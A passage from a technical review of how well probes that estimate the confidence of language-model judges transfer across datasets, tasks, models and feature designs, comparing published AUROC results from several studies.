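Qi and colleagues also claim that step-verdict alignment transfers across domains and that surface features do not. The matrix can't show whether this is true, because every probe in it uses all seven features. When they compare feature subsets, they train and test within one dataset at a time. Testing the claim would require training separate probes on structural and surface features in one dataset and scoring them on another.

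The published scores do provide some information about alignment, because the AUROC of a one-feature probe after transfer depends only on the sign of its weight. It equals the feature's own AUROC on the target, or one minus that if the sign is wrong. With a positive weight, alignment alone therefore scores 0.698 on the company's data, whichever dataset the probe was trained on. The FEVER-trained probe scores 0.761, so using all seven features with FEVER's weights adds 0.063.

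Alignment alone has two published scores on SummEval, 0.675 in the main results and 0.562 in the feature comparison. The FEVER-trained probe scores 0.623, which is 0.061 better than the lower value and 0.052 worse than the higher one. If the higher value is right, sorting verdicts by alignment, which needs no training, ranks them better than the probe does. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the SummEval result is weak evidence that training on FEVER helps.

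Alignment is also unlikely to be the main reason the FEVER-trained probe transfers well. Alignment alone scores close to chance on FEVER (0.529), though it adds something to the surface features, while the negation count alone scores 0.718. The FEVER-trained probe therefore probably depends heavily on a surface feature, yet it transfers better than the others.

Surface features do sometimes transfer. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked models whether they could answer a question, and the models wrote out their reasoning before replying yes or no. A logistic regression then predicted whether the model would answer correctly from features of that reasoning, including length, hedging words, negations and digits. When the regression was fitted and tested on the same benchmark, AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.77 across five benchmarks. Transfer between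 the two mathematics benchmarks gave 0.64 and 0.68, while nearly all transfers between dissimilar tasks were close to 0.50. VERDI's three datasets are fairly similar, so some transfer of surface features between them would be unsurprising.

Transfer between one pair of benchmarks in that study was as lopsided as in VERDI's matrix. A classifier trained on SQuAD, which Moran and Whiting had turned into a test of general knowledge by removing its passages, scored 0.67 on the legal benchmark LegalBench. A classifier trained on LegalBench scored 0.51 on SQuAD. So one dataset can be a better training source than another without being a fact-verification dataset.

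### Other explanations for FEVER's lead

FEVER may have been a good source because its labels are balanced, rather than because of its task. If a judge is right 90% of the time on both accurate and inaccurate texts, and nine in ten texts are accurate, then 99% of its YES verdicts are correct but only half of its NO verdicts are. A probe that gives every YES a higher score than every NO would then have an AUROC of 0.90. If half the texts are accurate, YES and NO verdicts are equally reliable, and the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.50.

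The FEVER sample was half Supported and half Refuted, so a probe fitted on it would gain little from recognising the verdict, unless the judge was much more accurate on one label. The SummEval data is far from balanced. *SummEval* lists 17 summarisation systems, 14 of which had an average consistency rating of at least 4.65 out of 5. The verdict is not among VERDI's features, but alignment and negations can partly reveal it. A probe fitted on SummEval may therefore learn to rely on the verdict, a shortcut that fails on FEVER.

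The probe could also transfer well just because it responds to negations. Thorne and colleagues changed FEVER's annotation software to discourage annotators from negating a claim just by adding "not", but many labels can still be predicted from the claim's wording. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a classifier that saw only the claims reached 79% accuracy on Supported and Refuted examples, compared with 92% when it also saw the evidence. If the judge makes more errors on negated claims, the probe learns to give lower scores to traces with many negations. On résumés, traces that end in NO are likely to contain phrases such as "no mention". If most of the statements are accurate, NO verdicts are also more likely to be wrong. The probe would then rank verdicts well on the company's data without detecting any fault in the judge's reasoning.

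Scoring YES and NO verdicts separately would show this, as would traces from Schuster and colleagues' symmetric test set. It pairs every claim with both supporting and refuting evidence, so the label can't be predicted from the claim's wording alone. Three classifiers trained on FEVER were 81% to 86% accurate on ordinary FEVER examples but only 56% to 59% accurate on the symmetric set.

Label balance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If SummEval and the company's data both consist mostly of accurate texts, a shortcut learned on one should help on the other, but the two transfers between them scored only 0.517 and 0.574.

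FEVER's labels may also be cleaner. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples, only four had the wrong label. Most of the other faulty examples had insufficient evidence, which could still matter here because the judge saw only the selected evidence. For summaries, *SummEval* reports that agreement among its experts was 0.41 in the first round of rating, where 1 is perfect, and 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores. These figures cover four qualities, and the experts disagreed most about coherence and relevance, so they probably agreed more about consistency than 0.71 suggests.

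Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, compared label quality across 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They had four models check each example, looked for well-argued disagreements with the published label, and reviewed 344 such cases by hand. After they corrected labels and removed ambiguous cases, the number of examples labelled as unsupported by the source fell from 47 to 21 in the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, but rose from 45 to 47 in the SciFact sample. FEVER was not among the 14, and the method misses any wrong label that matches all four models' answers, but the difference suggests that labels for news summaries can be much less reliable than labels for short claims like those in SciFact.

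Wrong labels in a source dataset train the probe to give correct verdicts low confidence. Wrong labels in a target dataset lower the measured AUROC. If a judge is wrong 10% of the time and 5% of the answer key is wrong at random, nearly a third of the verdicts marked as errors are actually correct. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.75 would then appear to score about 0.67. Poor labels could therefore explain both SummEval's low self-fit score and its weakness as a source.

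The traces from FEVER may be more varied. A regression can estimate a feature's weight only if the feature varies, and 500 claims about many subjects may produce a wider range of negations and quotations than summaries of 100 articles or statements about résumés. But the claim-level margin hardly varies on FEVER, so the FEVER traces probably vary more in some features and less in others. Comparing each feature's spread across the three datasets would be easy and need no new labels.

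### Transfer to a different judge

Qi and colleagues also tested transfer between judges. They fitted the probe on traces from GPT-4.1-mini and applied it to traces from three sizes of Qwen3.5, with the same benchmarks and prompts.

| Qwen3.5 judge | Probe fitted on GPT-4.1-mini | Self-fit on SummEval | Self-fit on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.699 |
| 9B | 0.693 | 0.654 | 0.648 |
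| 27B | 0.660 | 0.637 | 0.560 |

The transferred probe did at least as well as the self-fit probes in five of the six comparisons, but this does not mean that another model's traces are better training data. The self-fit scores varied widely between folds, with standard deviations from 0.06 to 0.19. Each judge also has only one transfer score, so it can't be matched to the self-fit score on a particular benchmark. If the transfer test pooled benchmarks, differences in their error rates could have raised the score, as with the company's criteria.

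The result is useful to someone who wants to change judges but keep the same task and prompt, since the old weights may work without new labels. It provides no evidence about the choice of source task. It may also overstate how well the probe would work on new material. All the judges evaluated the same benchmarks, so unless Qi and colleagues kept the training items out of the test, the probe was trained on GPT-4.1-mini's traces for the same texts on which it later scored Qwen.

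Different models often find the same items hard. Moran and Whiting compared two predictors of whether a model would answer correctly, using seven combinations of model and benchmark. One was how often the model said it could answer when asked 20 times, and the other was the average of many models' single yes-or-no replies. The average was the better predictor in six cases and almost equal in the seventh. A probe fitted on one judge could therefore perform well on a second because it has learned which claims are hard for both, for instance from the number of negations in the trace.

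## Choosing the task to train on

Comparing source tasks fairly means training the same kind of probe on each one and testing every probe on the same target task, with the same language model throughout. Qi and colleagues did this with three datasets. Most other researchers train on one dataset and test elsewhere, which shows how well that source transfers but not whether another would have done better. Two groups have compared a source that resembles fact verification with one that doesn't, and both found that the first did better. Neither group used FEVER, and one group's probes predicted something other than correctness.

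### Inference pairs and trivia questions

MNLI is a natural language inference benchmark of sentence pairs, each labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. FEVER has nearly the same form, pairing evidence with a claim and using three similar labels. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) trained probes on MNLI and on TriviaQA, then tested each probe on the other dataset.

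Their model, Gemma 3 27B, first answered each question. The researchers then showed it the question with its own answer and asked for a Y or N on whether the answer was correct. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at layer 30 of 62, taken at the line break just after the answer. The request to check the answer comes later in the prompt, so it can't affect that hidden state. The trivia set had 7,227 questions. From MNLI they used only the 3,395 neutral pairs, because the model almost always accepted its answers on the others.

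| What the probe predicts (AUROC) | MNLI to TriviaQA | TriviaQA self-fit | TriviaQA to MNLI | MNLI self-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model accepts its answer | 0.934 | 0.986 | 0.587 | 0.868 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.897 | 0.958 | 0.573 | 0.813 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.477 | 0.621 | 0.547 | 0.862 |

When predicting whether the model accepts its answer, the MNLI probe scores 0.052 below the self-fit probe on TriviaQA, preserving 89% of its advantage over chance. The TriviaQA probe scores 0.281 below the self-fit probe on MNLI, preserving 24%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI weights capture a general signal that is also present for trivia, while the trivia weights are too specific to trivia. For example, one feature might indicate doubt on both tasks, while another indicates doubt on trivia but varies at random on MNLI. Training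 on MNLI would give weight only to the shared feature, so the probe would work on both tasks. Training on trivia would give weight to both features, and on MNLI the random one could outweigh the shared one.

The mix of labels could also matter, as it could for FEVER. The model accepted 98% of its right trivia answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it rejected only about 9% overall, and most of those were wrong. On MNLI it rejected about 54%, and half of those were right. A trivia probe can therefore do well by recognising wrong answers, which helps much less on MNLI. But the asymmetry is just as clear among wrong answers alone, where a probe can't use this shortcut, so the label mix probably isn't the whole explanation. Training a trivia probe on equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers would test this directly, with the model's own decisions as labels.

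These scores measure how well a probe predicts the model's opinion of its answer, which is a poor guide to correctness. A probe that predicted this opinion perfectly, giving one score to every answer the model accepted and a lower one to every answer it rejected, would have an AUROC for correctness of only 0.65 on TriviaQA and 0.60 on MNLI. A graded score can do better. The trivia probe's score had a correlation of 0.46 with correctness on TriviaQA, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80 if the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance. Kumaran and colleagues give no such figure for the transferred probe. Anyone who can run the model can also ask for its opinion, so the probe mainly saves that step.

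Transfer failed in both directions when probes predicted whether the model could correct its mistakes. Among wrong answers that the model went on to change, a probe fitted on MNLI predicted fairly well which MNLI changes would succeed (AUROC 0.862), but it did slightly worse than chance on TriviaQA (0.477). This is plausible because correcting a trivia answer requires knowing another fact, while correcting an MNLI answer only requires choosing between the two remaining labels. Probes from the same source task, model and layer can therefore transfer well for one prediction and not at all for another.

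Who wrote the answers also matters. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write clearly wrong answers to 1,929 of the trivia questions and asked Gemma to check them. The probe trained on Gemma's own answers predicted these checks with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.985 for a probe fitted on the new answers. This drop is larger than the one from MNLI to TriviaQA, even though the questions came from the same dataset. Judges usually assess text that someone else wrote, so a task in which the model checks its own answers may be a poor one to train on.

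### True or false statements and exam questions

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict correctness, using short true and false statements, some affirmative and some negative. The statements covered six topics, including animals, cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B had no passage to consult, so this is fact verification from memory. They fitted four kinds of classifier to the model's hidden state at the last token, including logistic regression and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two groups.

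One target was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Bao and colleagues took 50 questions from each subject and paired each once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. The probe had to give higher scores to the right answers. They also fitted probes on 70% of these examples and tested them on the other 30%, but these probes generally had lower AUROCs than the probes trained on statements.

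Self-fit scores are therefore not always an upper limit. One possible reason is that the model's hidden states didn't encode the right answers to many of the exam questions, so the labels acted as noise during training. Labels on simple statements, such as "a salmon is a fish", are more likely to match something in a capable model's hidden states. The format may also contribute, because each MMLU example ends with the letter of an option rather than the answer itself. Bao and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

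They also used a probe trained on statements to filter answers to TriviaQA. The model sampled 20 answers to each question, and 55.3% of the answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, which they had not adjusted for trivia, the probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that about 80% of the rejected answers were wrong, but that the probe rejected only about 35% of the wrong answers.

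How well statements work as a source depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The probes beat chance on none of the six topics with Llama 2 7B, four with Llama 3.1 8B, and all six with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The failure on negated statements that *Truth is Universal* describes may therefore be less of a problem in stronger models, though beating chance (an AUROC of 0.5) is a low standard.

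Probes trained on single statements also beat chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". A judge that must reject a summary if any of its claims is false faces a similar problem, because it is in effect checking claims joined by "and". However, the joined statements used facts that also appeared in training, so only the logic was new.

### One verification source, many targets

Other researchers have trained only on verification, so their results show how far it transfers but not how it compares with other sources. Mahaut and colleagues made a fairly mild change, since both their source and target tasks were fact verification from memory. They trained on 54,000 statements from LAMA T-REx, a collection of facts extracted from Wikipedia. They made half of the statements false by replacing one item with another of the same type, such as France with China as a birthplace. The target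 was PopQA, a set of short questions about people and things. They turned each question and answer into a statement of the form "The answer to [question] is [answer]".

They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how many of the statements a probe ranks highly are true. Random scores give 0.5 when half the statements are true, as here. Across seven models, probes scored 0.59 to 0.81 on PopQA, 0.15 to 0.31 below their scores on LAMA. Part of the fall may reflect harder statements, since no probe was fitted on PopQA statements for comparison. Scores fell least for the probe on Falcon 40B Instruct and most for the probe on Mistral 7B. When asked the PopQA questions directly, Falcon 40B Instruct gave the most correct answers (23%) and Mistral 7B the fewest (14%). This fits the idea that a truth probe works only where the model knows something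 about the subject.

The LAMA probes, trained in English, scored 0.73 to 0.91 on French translations of the LAMA statements and 0.61 to 0.91 on Polish ones. Changing the language often lowered scores less than moving to another set of English statements.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, used a wider range of targets. They combined PopQA questions with answers from Llama 3.1 8B to make claims, trained several detectors on these claims, and tested the detectors on unseen PopQA claims and eight other datasets. Some of the eight contain simple template sentences about cities or companies, some contain claims extracted from long machine-written texts, and two, AVeriTeC and X-Fact, contain real-world claims that people had checked. They gave the model each claim without evidence.

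Vazhentsev and colleagues' detector, INTRA, combines the middle layers of the model. At each layer, it takes a weighted average of all the tokens' hidden states, with learned weights, and a linear classifier turns this average into a score. A regression then combines the layers' scores. The researchers compared INTRA with a linear probe on one layer and with two methods that need no training. The first uses the probability the model assigns to the claim's wording. The second gives the model ten examples, then asks it for a short explanation and a verdict of TRUE or FALSE.

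Their overall averages include PopQA, where the trained detectors have an advantage. The table lists PopQA separately from the other eight sets, whose scores are simple averages.

| AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PopQA (source)** | | | |
| INTRA | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.840 |
| One-layer probe | 0.886 | 0.858 | 0.821 |
| Probability of the claim | 0.782 | 0.753 | 0.715 |
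| Asking the model | 0.728 | 0.640 | 0.630 |
| **Eight other sets** | | | |
| INTRA | 0.762 | 0.711 | 0.676 |
| One-layer probe | 0.679 | 0.663 | 0.633 |
| Probability of the claim | 0.708 | 0.682 | 0.658 |
| Asking the model | 0.749 | 0.730 | 0.700 |

On PopQA, INTRA beats asking the model by 0.165 or more. On the new sets, it is ahead by only 0.013 with Llama and behind with Ministral and Phi-4-mini. The one-layer probe does almost as well as INTRA on PopQA, but worse than the untrained probability on the new sets. The same training claims gave a transferred score of 0.762 with one probe design and 0.679 with another, so the choice of source can't be judged apart from the design of the probe.

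INTRA still has an advantage in speed. In a test with Ministral, it took about 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for asking the model and 950 for asking it with web search results.

The averages cover a wide range of scores. With Llama, INTRA scored 0.990 on template sentences about cities and 0.930 on those about companies, but only 0.667 on the real-world claims in AVeriTeC and 0.571 on those in X-Fact. With the other two models, it scored between 0.55 and 0.59 on both sets of real-world claims. A probe tested only on template sentences would therefore look far more general than it is. Missing knowledge is probably part of the problem, because giving Llama search results raised its score on X-Fact from 0.519 to 0.733.

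One comparison in the study suggests that similarity between the source and target tasks matters. UHead, a detector designed for claims in long generated texts, narrowly beat INTRA on claims from long answers about obscure subjects, 0.742 to 0.735. It also won on its own dataset but lost on the other seven, scoring 0.616 on the cities set, where INTRA scored 0.990. UHead and INTRA differ in design as well as training data, so the training data may not explain these results.

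A truth probe can provide confidence in a judge's verdict when the judge is deciding whether a claim is true. If the probe gives the claim a score of t, the confidence is t for a YES verdict and 1 − t for a NO verdict, so a NO verdict on a claim scored at 0.3 has a confidence of 0.7. This is most useful when the probe and the judge make different mistakes. If both depend on the same model's memory, an error in that memory can produce both a wrong YES verdict and a high probe score.

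### Recall, logic and mathematics

Transfer is harder when the target task requires a different kind of work. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tried to predict, before a model answers a question, whether its answer will be right. The study used nine datasets in three domains: factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA), logical reasoning and mathematics. Kale first fitted a probe on hidden states taken after the answer, then trained a second predictor to reproduce the probe's scores using only hidden states from before the answer. Kale calls this method distillation.

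Averaged over five open models, transfer to an unseen dataset in the same domain worked. The distilled predictors had lower calibration error than ordinary probes trained on the same pre-answer hidden states, and they transferred best within factual recall. Transfer between domains was much worse. The distilled predictors had no consistent advantage there, and the results varied with the model and the amount of training data. Kale concludes that these hidden states do not appear to contain a universal confidence signal.

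This is evidence against the idea that a factual source works everywhere, but it does not test fact verification, because all three factual datasets contain questions rather than claims to check. Kale also judged transfer by ECE, which can be poor even when the ranking is good. The datasets were sampled so that between 35% and 65% of answers were right. A probe could therefore move from a task with 65% accuracy to one with 35%, rank the answers as well as before and still give scores that were about 0.3 too high.

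Mathematics also offers little signal for a transferred probe to detect. Within each domain, probes on hidden states taken after the answer had an average AUROC of 0.756 for factual recall, 0.722 for logic and 0.668 for mathematics. For hidden states taken before the answer, the averages were 0.696, 0.628 and 0.634. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia classifier transferred well to arithmetic, but they had retrained the whole model, so the two results may not conflict.

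Another approach trains the model itself to state its confidence. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, did this by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. The reward was

r = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81. The model therefore gains from being right and from reporting its doubts accurately.

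The researchers compared asking for a single confidence number with asking for probabilities that cover all possible answers and add to 1. They tested a small Qwen model on three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which they treated as outside the training distribution. With a single number, training reduced the average ECE from 0.425 to 0.318 but also reduced AUROC from 0.658 to 0.624. With a full set of probabilities, ECE fell from 0.202 to 0.180 and AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.705. These averages mix familiar and unfamiliar questions, so they don't measure transfer cleanly, but they do show that the way a model expresses confidence can determine whether training improves or harms its ranking.

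### Fact-checkers in new domains

Systems that give fact-checking verdicts also do worse on new data. Pan and colleagues' FEVER-trained model scored well below one trained on VitaminC when both were tested on VitaminC. A large general model with no special training has the same difficulty. When Vazhentsev and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to judge claims from memory, its AUROC was 0.995 on the city sentences, 0.767 on AVeriTeC and 0.628 on X-Fact.

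This means that a transferred confidence probe's weights may suit the new task less well, and the judge also makes more mistakes, possibly of a different kind. The probe will detect the additional mistakes only if they resemble those in its training data. Otherwise, its scores will be too high.

FEVER can be good training data for a confidence probe even if it is poor training data for a fact-checker. A fact-checker must learn what makes a claim true or false, and it can also learn the habits of FEVER's annotators. A probe with seven features is much less able to memorise those habits, though its weight on negations may still reflect them.

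### What the better sources have in common

The table lists the transfer tests. Scores are AUROCs unless marked otherwise. Because the studies used different models and probes, scores aren't comparable across rows.

| Study | Source | Target | What the probe predicts | Transferred score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | MNLI | TriviaQA | the model's own check | 0.934 | 0.986 (self-fit) |
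| Kumaran and colleagues | TriviaQA | MNLI | the model's own check | 0.587 | 0.868 (self-fit) |
| Bao and colleagues | true and false statements | MMLU | whether the given answer is right | generally above self-fit | self-fit on MMLU |
| Mahaut and colleagues | LAMA statements | PopQA statements | whether the statement is true | 0.59 to 0.81 (AUPRC) | 0.87 to 0.96 (on LAMA) |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | PopQA claims | eight other sets of claims | whether the claim is true | 0.676 to 0.762 | 0.700 to 0.749 (asking the model) |
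| Kale | one of recall, logic and maths | another of the three | whether the coming answer will be right | no consistent gain (ECE) | probe without distillation |

In the studies where a verification-like source did well, the probe used hidden states from after the model had processed a complete claim or answer. Kale's transferred predictors had only the question, and Kale's self-fit scores show that less information about correctness is available at that stage. But a complete answer does not ensure good transfer, since Kumaran and colleagues' trivia probe also used states from after the answer and transferred badly.

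The better sources often have balanced labels too. LAMA's statements were half true and half false, the model rejected about half of its MNLI answers, and Qi and colleagues' FEVER sample was balanced. But Bao and colleagues' MMLU examples were also half right and half wrong, with the answer in view, and they were a worse source than simple statements. Balance may help, but it can't explain that difference.

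The difference between the simple statements and the exam questions is probably that the model more often knows the answer for the simple statements. FEVER and MNLI have a similar advantage because their prompts contain all the necessary information. In each case, the labels are more likely to correspond to something the model can work out, so the probe has a clearer signal to fit. Mahaut and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since their probe transferred best on the model that knew the most PopQA answers and worst on the one that knew the fewest.

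None of these properties is unique to fact verification. A researcher could take easy trivia questions, show the model a right answer to half of them and a wrong answer to the rest, and train a probe on its hidden states after each answer. If that probe transferred as well as one trained on FEVER or a set of simple statements, the advantage would come from how the examples were built. Other kinds of training data have already worked in some cases. For example, Moran and Whiting's general-knowledge classifier transferred to legal questions.

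When a judge compares summaries with articles, most of its errors are reading errors, so claims paired with evidence are a more natural training source than statements checked from memory. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on statements checked from memory still beat chance on three tasks that supply a passage. One was XSum, a set of news summaries, but the true summaries came from the original dataset and the false ones from a collection of machine-written summaries. A probe could have separated them partly by style, without comparing them with the article.

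## Choosing features that still work on a new task

A probe's design affects how well it transfers, as Vazhentsev and colleagues' comparison of INTRA with a one-layer probe showed. Most studies change the features, the training data and the classifier all at once, which makes it hard to tell what helped. Srey and colleagues varied one part at a time. They tested their 19 feature sets on these datasets:

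- Question answering: TriviaQA, SciQ (science) and PopQA, all with short free-form answers.
- Verification: BoolQ and StrategyQA, with yes-or-no answers.
- Multiple choice: ARC (science) and CommonsenseQA.

The model answered at least 1,000 questions from each dataset without writing out any reasoning. A linear probe then learned from 80% of the answers to predict which were right.

"Verification" has a looser meaning here than in FEVER, because neither BoolQ nor StrategyQA asks whether evidence supports a written claim. BoolQ supplies a passage and asks a yes-or-no question about it. This is still fairly close to Qi and colleagues' FEVER task, because the model compares two short texts and the probe predicts whether the model's answer is right. StrategyQA supplies no passage, so the model must combine facts from memory to answer questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

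### Three sets of internal features

The mean embedding is the average hidden state over all the tokens of the answer and all the layers of the model:

mean embedding = Σₗ Σₜ h(l, t) / (T(L + 1))

Here h(l, t) is the hidden state at layer l for token t, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and L + 1 is the number of layers plus one for the input embedding. The result is a list of numbers, 4,096 in a model such as Mistral 7B.

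The Lookback Ratio measures how much attention the model pays to the prompt compared with its own answer so far. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head has its own pattern of attention. For one head and one answer token:

ratio = a / (a + b)

The average attention per prompt token is a, and the average per earlier answer token is b. If 20 prompt tokens share 60% of the attention and five earlier answer tokens share 40%, then a is 0.03, b is 0.08 and the ratio a/(a + b) is 0.27. Srey and colleagues average this ratio over the answer to get one number per head, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 numbers.

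Internal Variance consists of only three numbers:

circular variance = 1 − ‖average over layers of m(l)/‖m(l)‖‖

covariance determinant = log det(C) / (L + 1)

entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

In the first formula, m(l) is the hidden state at layer l averaged over the answer, and the double bars denote vector length. Circular variance is 0 if m(l) points in the same direction at every layer, and it approaches 1 as the directions cancel out. C is the covariance matrix between layers, with 0.001 added along its diagonal. Its determinant is large when the layers vary a lot and independently of each other. In the third formula, pₜ(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v at position t, so entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token.

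### Scores within and between groups

The table gives AUROCs for these features, for each of the three parts of Internal Variance, and for the ten highest token probabilities. The scores on the source dataset are averages over five models, while the transferred scores are for one of the five, Qwen-3-8B.

| Features | Numbers per answer | Source dataset | New dataset, same group | New dataset, different group |
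|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding | thousands | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback Ratio | one per head | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal Variance | 3 | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest probabilities | 10 | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Covariance determinant | 1 | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |
| Circular variance | 1 | 0.515 | 0.613 | 0.584 |
| Entropy | 1 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

The Lookback Ratio scores highest of the 19 feature sets on a new dataset from the same group, but it is close to chance on one from a different group. Internal Variance ranks seventh within groups and first between them. A researcher who chose features by their scores on the source dataset would pick the mean embedding or the Lookback Ratio, both poor choices for a new kind of task.

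One reason for the Lookback Ratio's fall may be that it depends on the lengths of the answer and the prompt. The first answer token has no earlier answer tokens to attend to, so b is 0 and the ratio is 1 whatever the model does. This fixes one of the two values averaged over a two-token answer, but only one of ten in a ten-token answer. A longer prompt also lowers the ratio. If the same 60% of attention covers 200 prompt tokens instead of 20, the ratio in the example falls from 0.27 to 0.04. Weights fitted on trivia questions may therefore partly respond to these lengths when applied to BoolQ, where every prompt contains a passage.

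Srey and colleagues conclude that structured, compressed features are more robust to a change of task. Their scores support this mainly for Internal Variance. They also name the ten highest probabilities as robust, but these score 0.588 between groups, lower than the mean embedding. Each transferred score comes from a single training run. When they repeated the comparison with Gemma 3 12B, hidden states and attention again lost much of their lead, but the order of the features changed substantially and no set dominated.

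These averages don't rank the source tasks either. Seven datasets allow 32 transfers between groups, and BoolQ or StrategyQA is the source in only ten. Srey and colleagues also plot the results for each dataset, but they use these plots to compare features. Their main observation about sources is that single-input probes trained on different datasets sometimes rank the same target's answers in nearly opposite orders. The study therefore neither supports nor contradicts the idea that verification is the best source.

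### Larger probes and single numbers

Srey and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with two small neural networks. On the source dataset, the networks improved results for some weak features but added little for hidden states and attention. On new datasets, they generally did worse than the linear probe.

A linear probe on 4,096 inputs has 4,097 parameters. One of the two networks tested has one hidden layer of 32 units and 131,137 parameters, and it had about 800 training examples. It can learn combinations, for example that one feature signals an error only when a second is high and a third is low. Some of these combinations will hold in the source dataset by chance or because of its format, and are unlikely to hold elsewhere. Even the linear probe has five times as many parameters as examples, which may explain part of its own loss in performance. With Internal Variance as its input,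 the linear probe has four parameters.

A probe with few inputs can still fail to transfer, as the single-number features show. With one input, a probe can learn only whether high values indicate right or wrong answers, and this can differ between tasks. High entropy on a trivia question may mean that the model is guessing, but on a question with several acceptable wordings, it may only mean that the model could have phrased a correct answer differently. Entropy's average score was 0.421. If it scored 0.70 with the right sign and 0.30 with the wrong one on every target, the probe would have had the right sign in only about 30% of transfers.

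The same problem explains why the covariance determinant appears to improve on a new dataset. When a feature is only weakly related to correctness, a small training set can give it the wrong sign even for its own test set, and another dataset may happen to give it the right one. Srey and colleagues warn against interpreting such gains as a benefit of transfer.

Internal Variance combines three numbers that individually score 0.661, 0.584 and 0.421 between groups but reach 0.746 together. A linear probe can subtract one number from another, which removes influences they share. For instance, if longer answers raise both entropy and the variation between layers, the difference between the two may track correctness better than either alone.

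### Adding output probabilities to hidden states

Another approach is to keep the hidden states and add a few numbers that should mean the same thing on any dataset. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, call these data-agnostic features. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and the entropy of those probabilities. Sorting preserves how confident the model was but removes which letter it chose. For short answers, they calculated the negative log of each token's probability and the entropy at each token's position, then used the average and maximum of each quantity over the answer.

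They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to the 4,096 hidden-state values at a middle layer, with and without the added features. Each answer format had three datasets, covering factual knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense. For each format, the table shows the average self-fit score across the three datasets and the average score across the six transfers between them.

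| AUROC | Self-fit, hidden states only | Transferred, hidden states only | Transferred, with added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.580 | 0.585 |
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 0.795 | 0.676 | 0.703 |
| Llama 2 7B, short answers | 0.790 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Mistral 7B, short answers | 0.834 | 0.659 | 0.696 |

The added features raised AUROC in 21 of the 24 transfers, but most of the loss remained. The largest gain, from 0.669 to 0.782, was for a Llama probe trained on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and tested on TriviaQA. A probe fitted on TriviaQA's hidden states scored 0.796. A probe trained on the four added features alone would show how much the hidden states still contributed after this transfer.

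All three failures involved Llama and SWAG, a dataset that asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. Ha and Vo suggest that the forest gave the added features too little weight. They measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions and found that none of the five added features ranked first in the forest trained on SWAG. But in two of the three failures, the forest was trained on RACE or MMLU and tested on SWAG, and the added features did rank at the top in those forests. In those two cases, the probabilities probably predicted correctness poorly on SWAG, so giving them more weight would not have helped.

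Ha and Vo also tried keeping only the 300 hidden-state values most correlated with correctness, which made the added features more prominent. In the Mistral forest trained on MMLU, the added features' average contribution was 0.018 to 0.052 with 300 hidden-state values and 0.008 to 0.011 with all 4,096. The effect on transfer was less consistent. Ha and Vo expected the added features to help most with 300 values, less with 4,096, and least with the 20,480 from five layers. That order held in seven of nine tests for three of the four combinations of model and answer format, but in only three of nine for the fourth, Llama on multiple choice. Because the correlations came from the source dataset, this method may also keep values that are useful only there.

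### A new dataset and a new language

The type of shift can change which features work best. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors of false answers for six models on three question sets: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; an Arabic translation of it; and HalluScore, written independently in Arabic. All three contain open-ended questions, so moving between them changes the dataset or language but not the task.

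Their hidden-state features compare the hidden states at successive layers, rather than using the raw states, through cosine similarity (how closely two directions align) and Wasserstein distance (how far apart two distributions are). This makes them closer to Internal Variance than to the mean embedding. The attention features apply the same measures to attention. The probability features summarise the model's confidence in each token, including its lowest value and how sharply it changed.

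The table gives the average AUROC over the six models and all the relevant pairs of datasets.

| Features | Same dataset | Other Arabic dataset | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state comparisons | 0.684 | 0.647 | 0.556 |
| Attention comparisons | 0.620 | 0.585 | 0.611 |
| Token probabilities | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.578 |
| All three | 0.715 | 0.687 | 0.605 |

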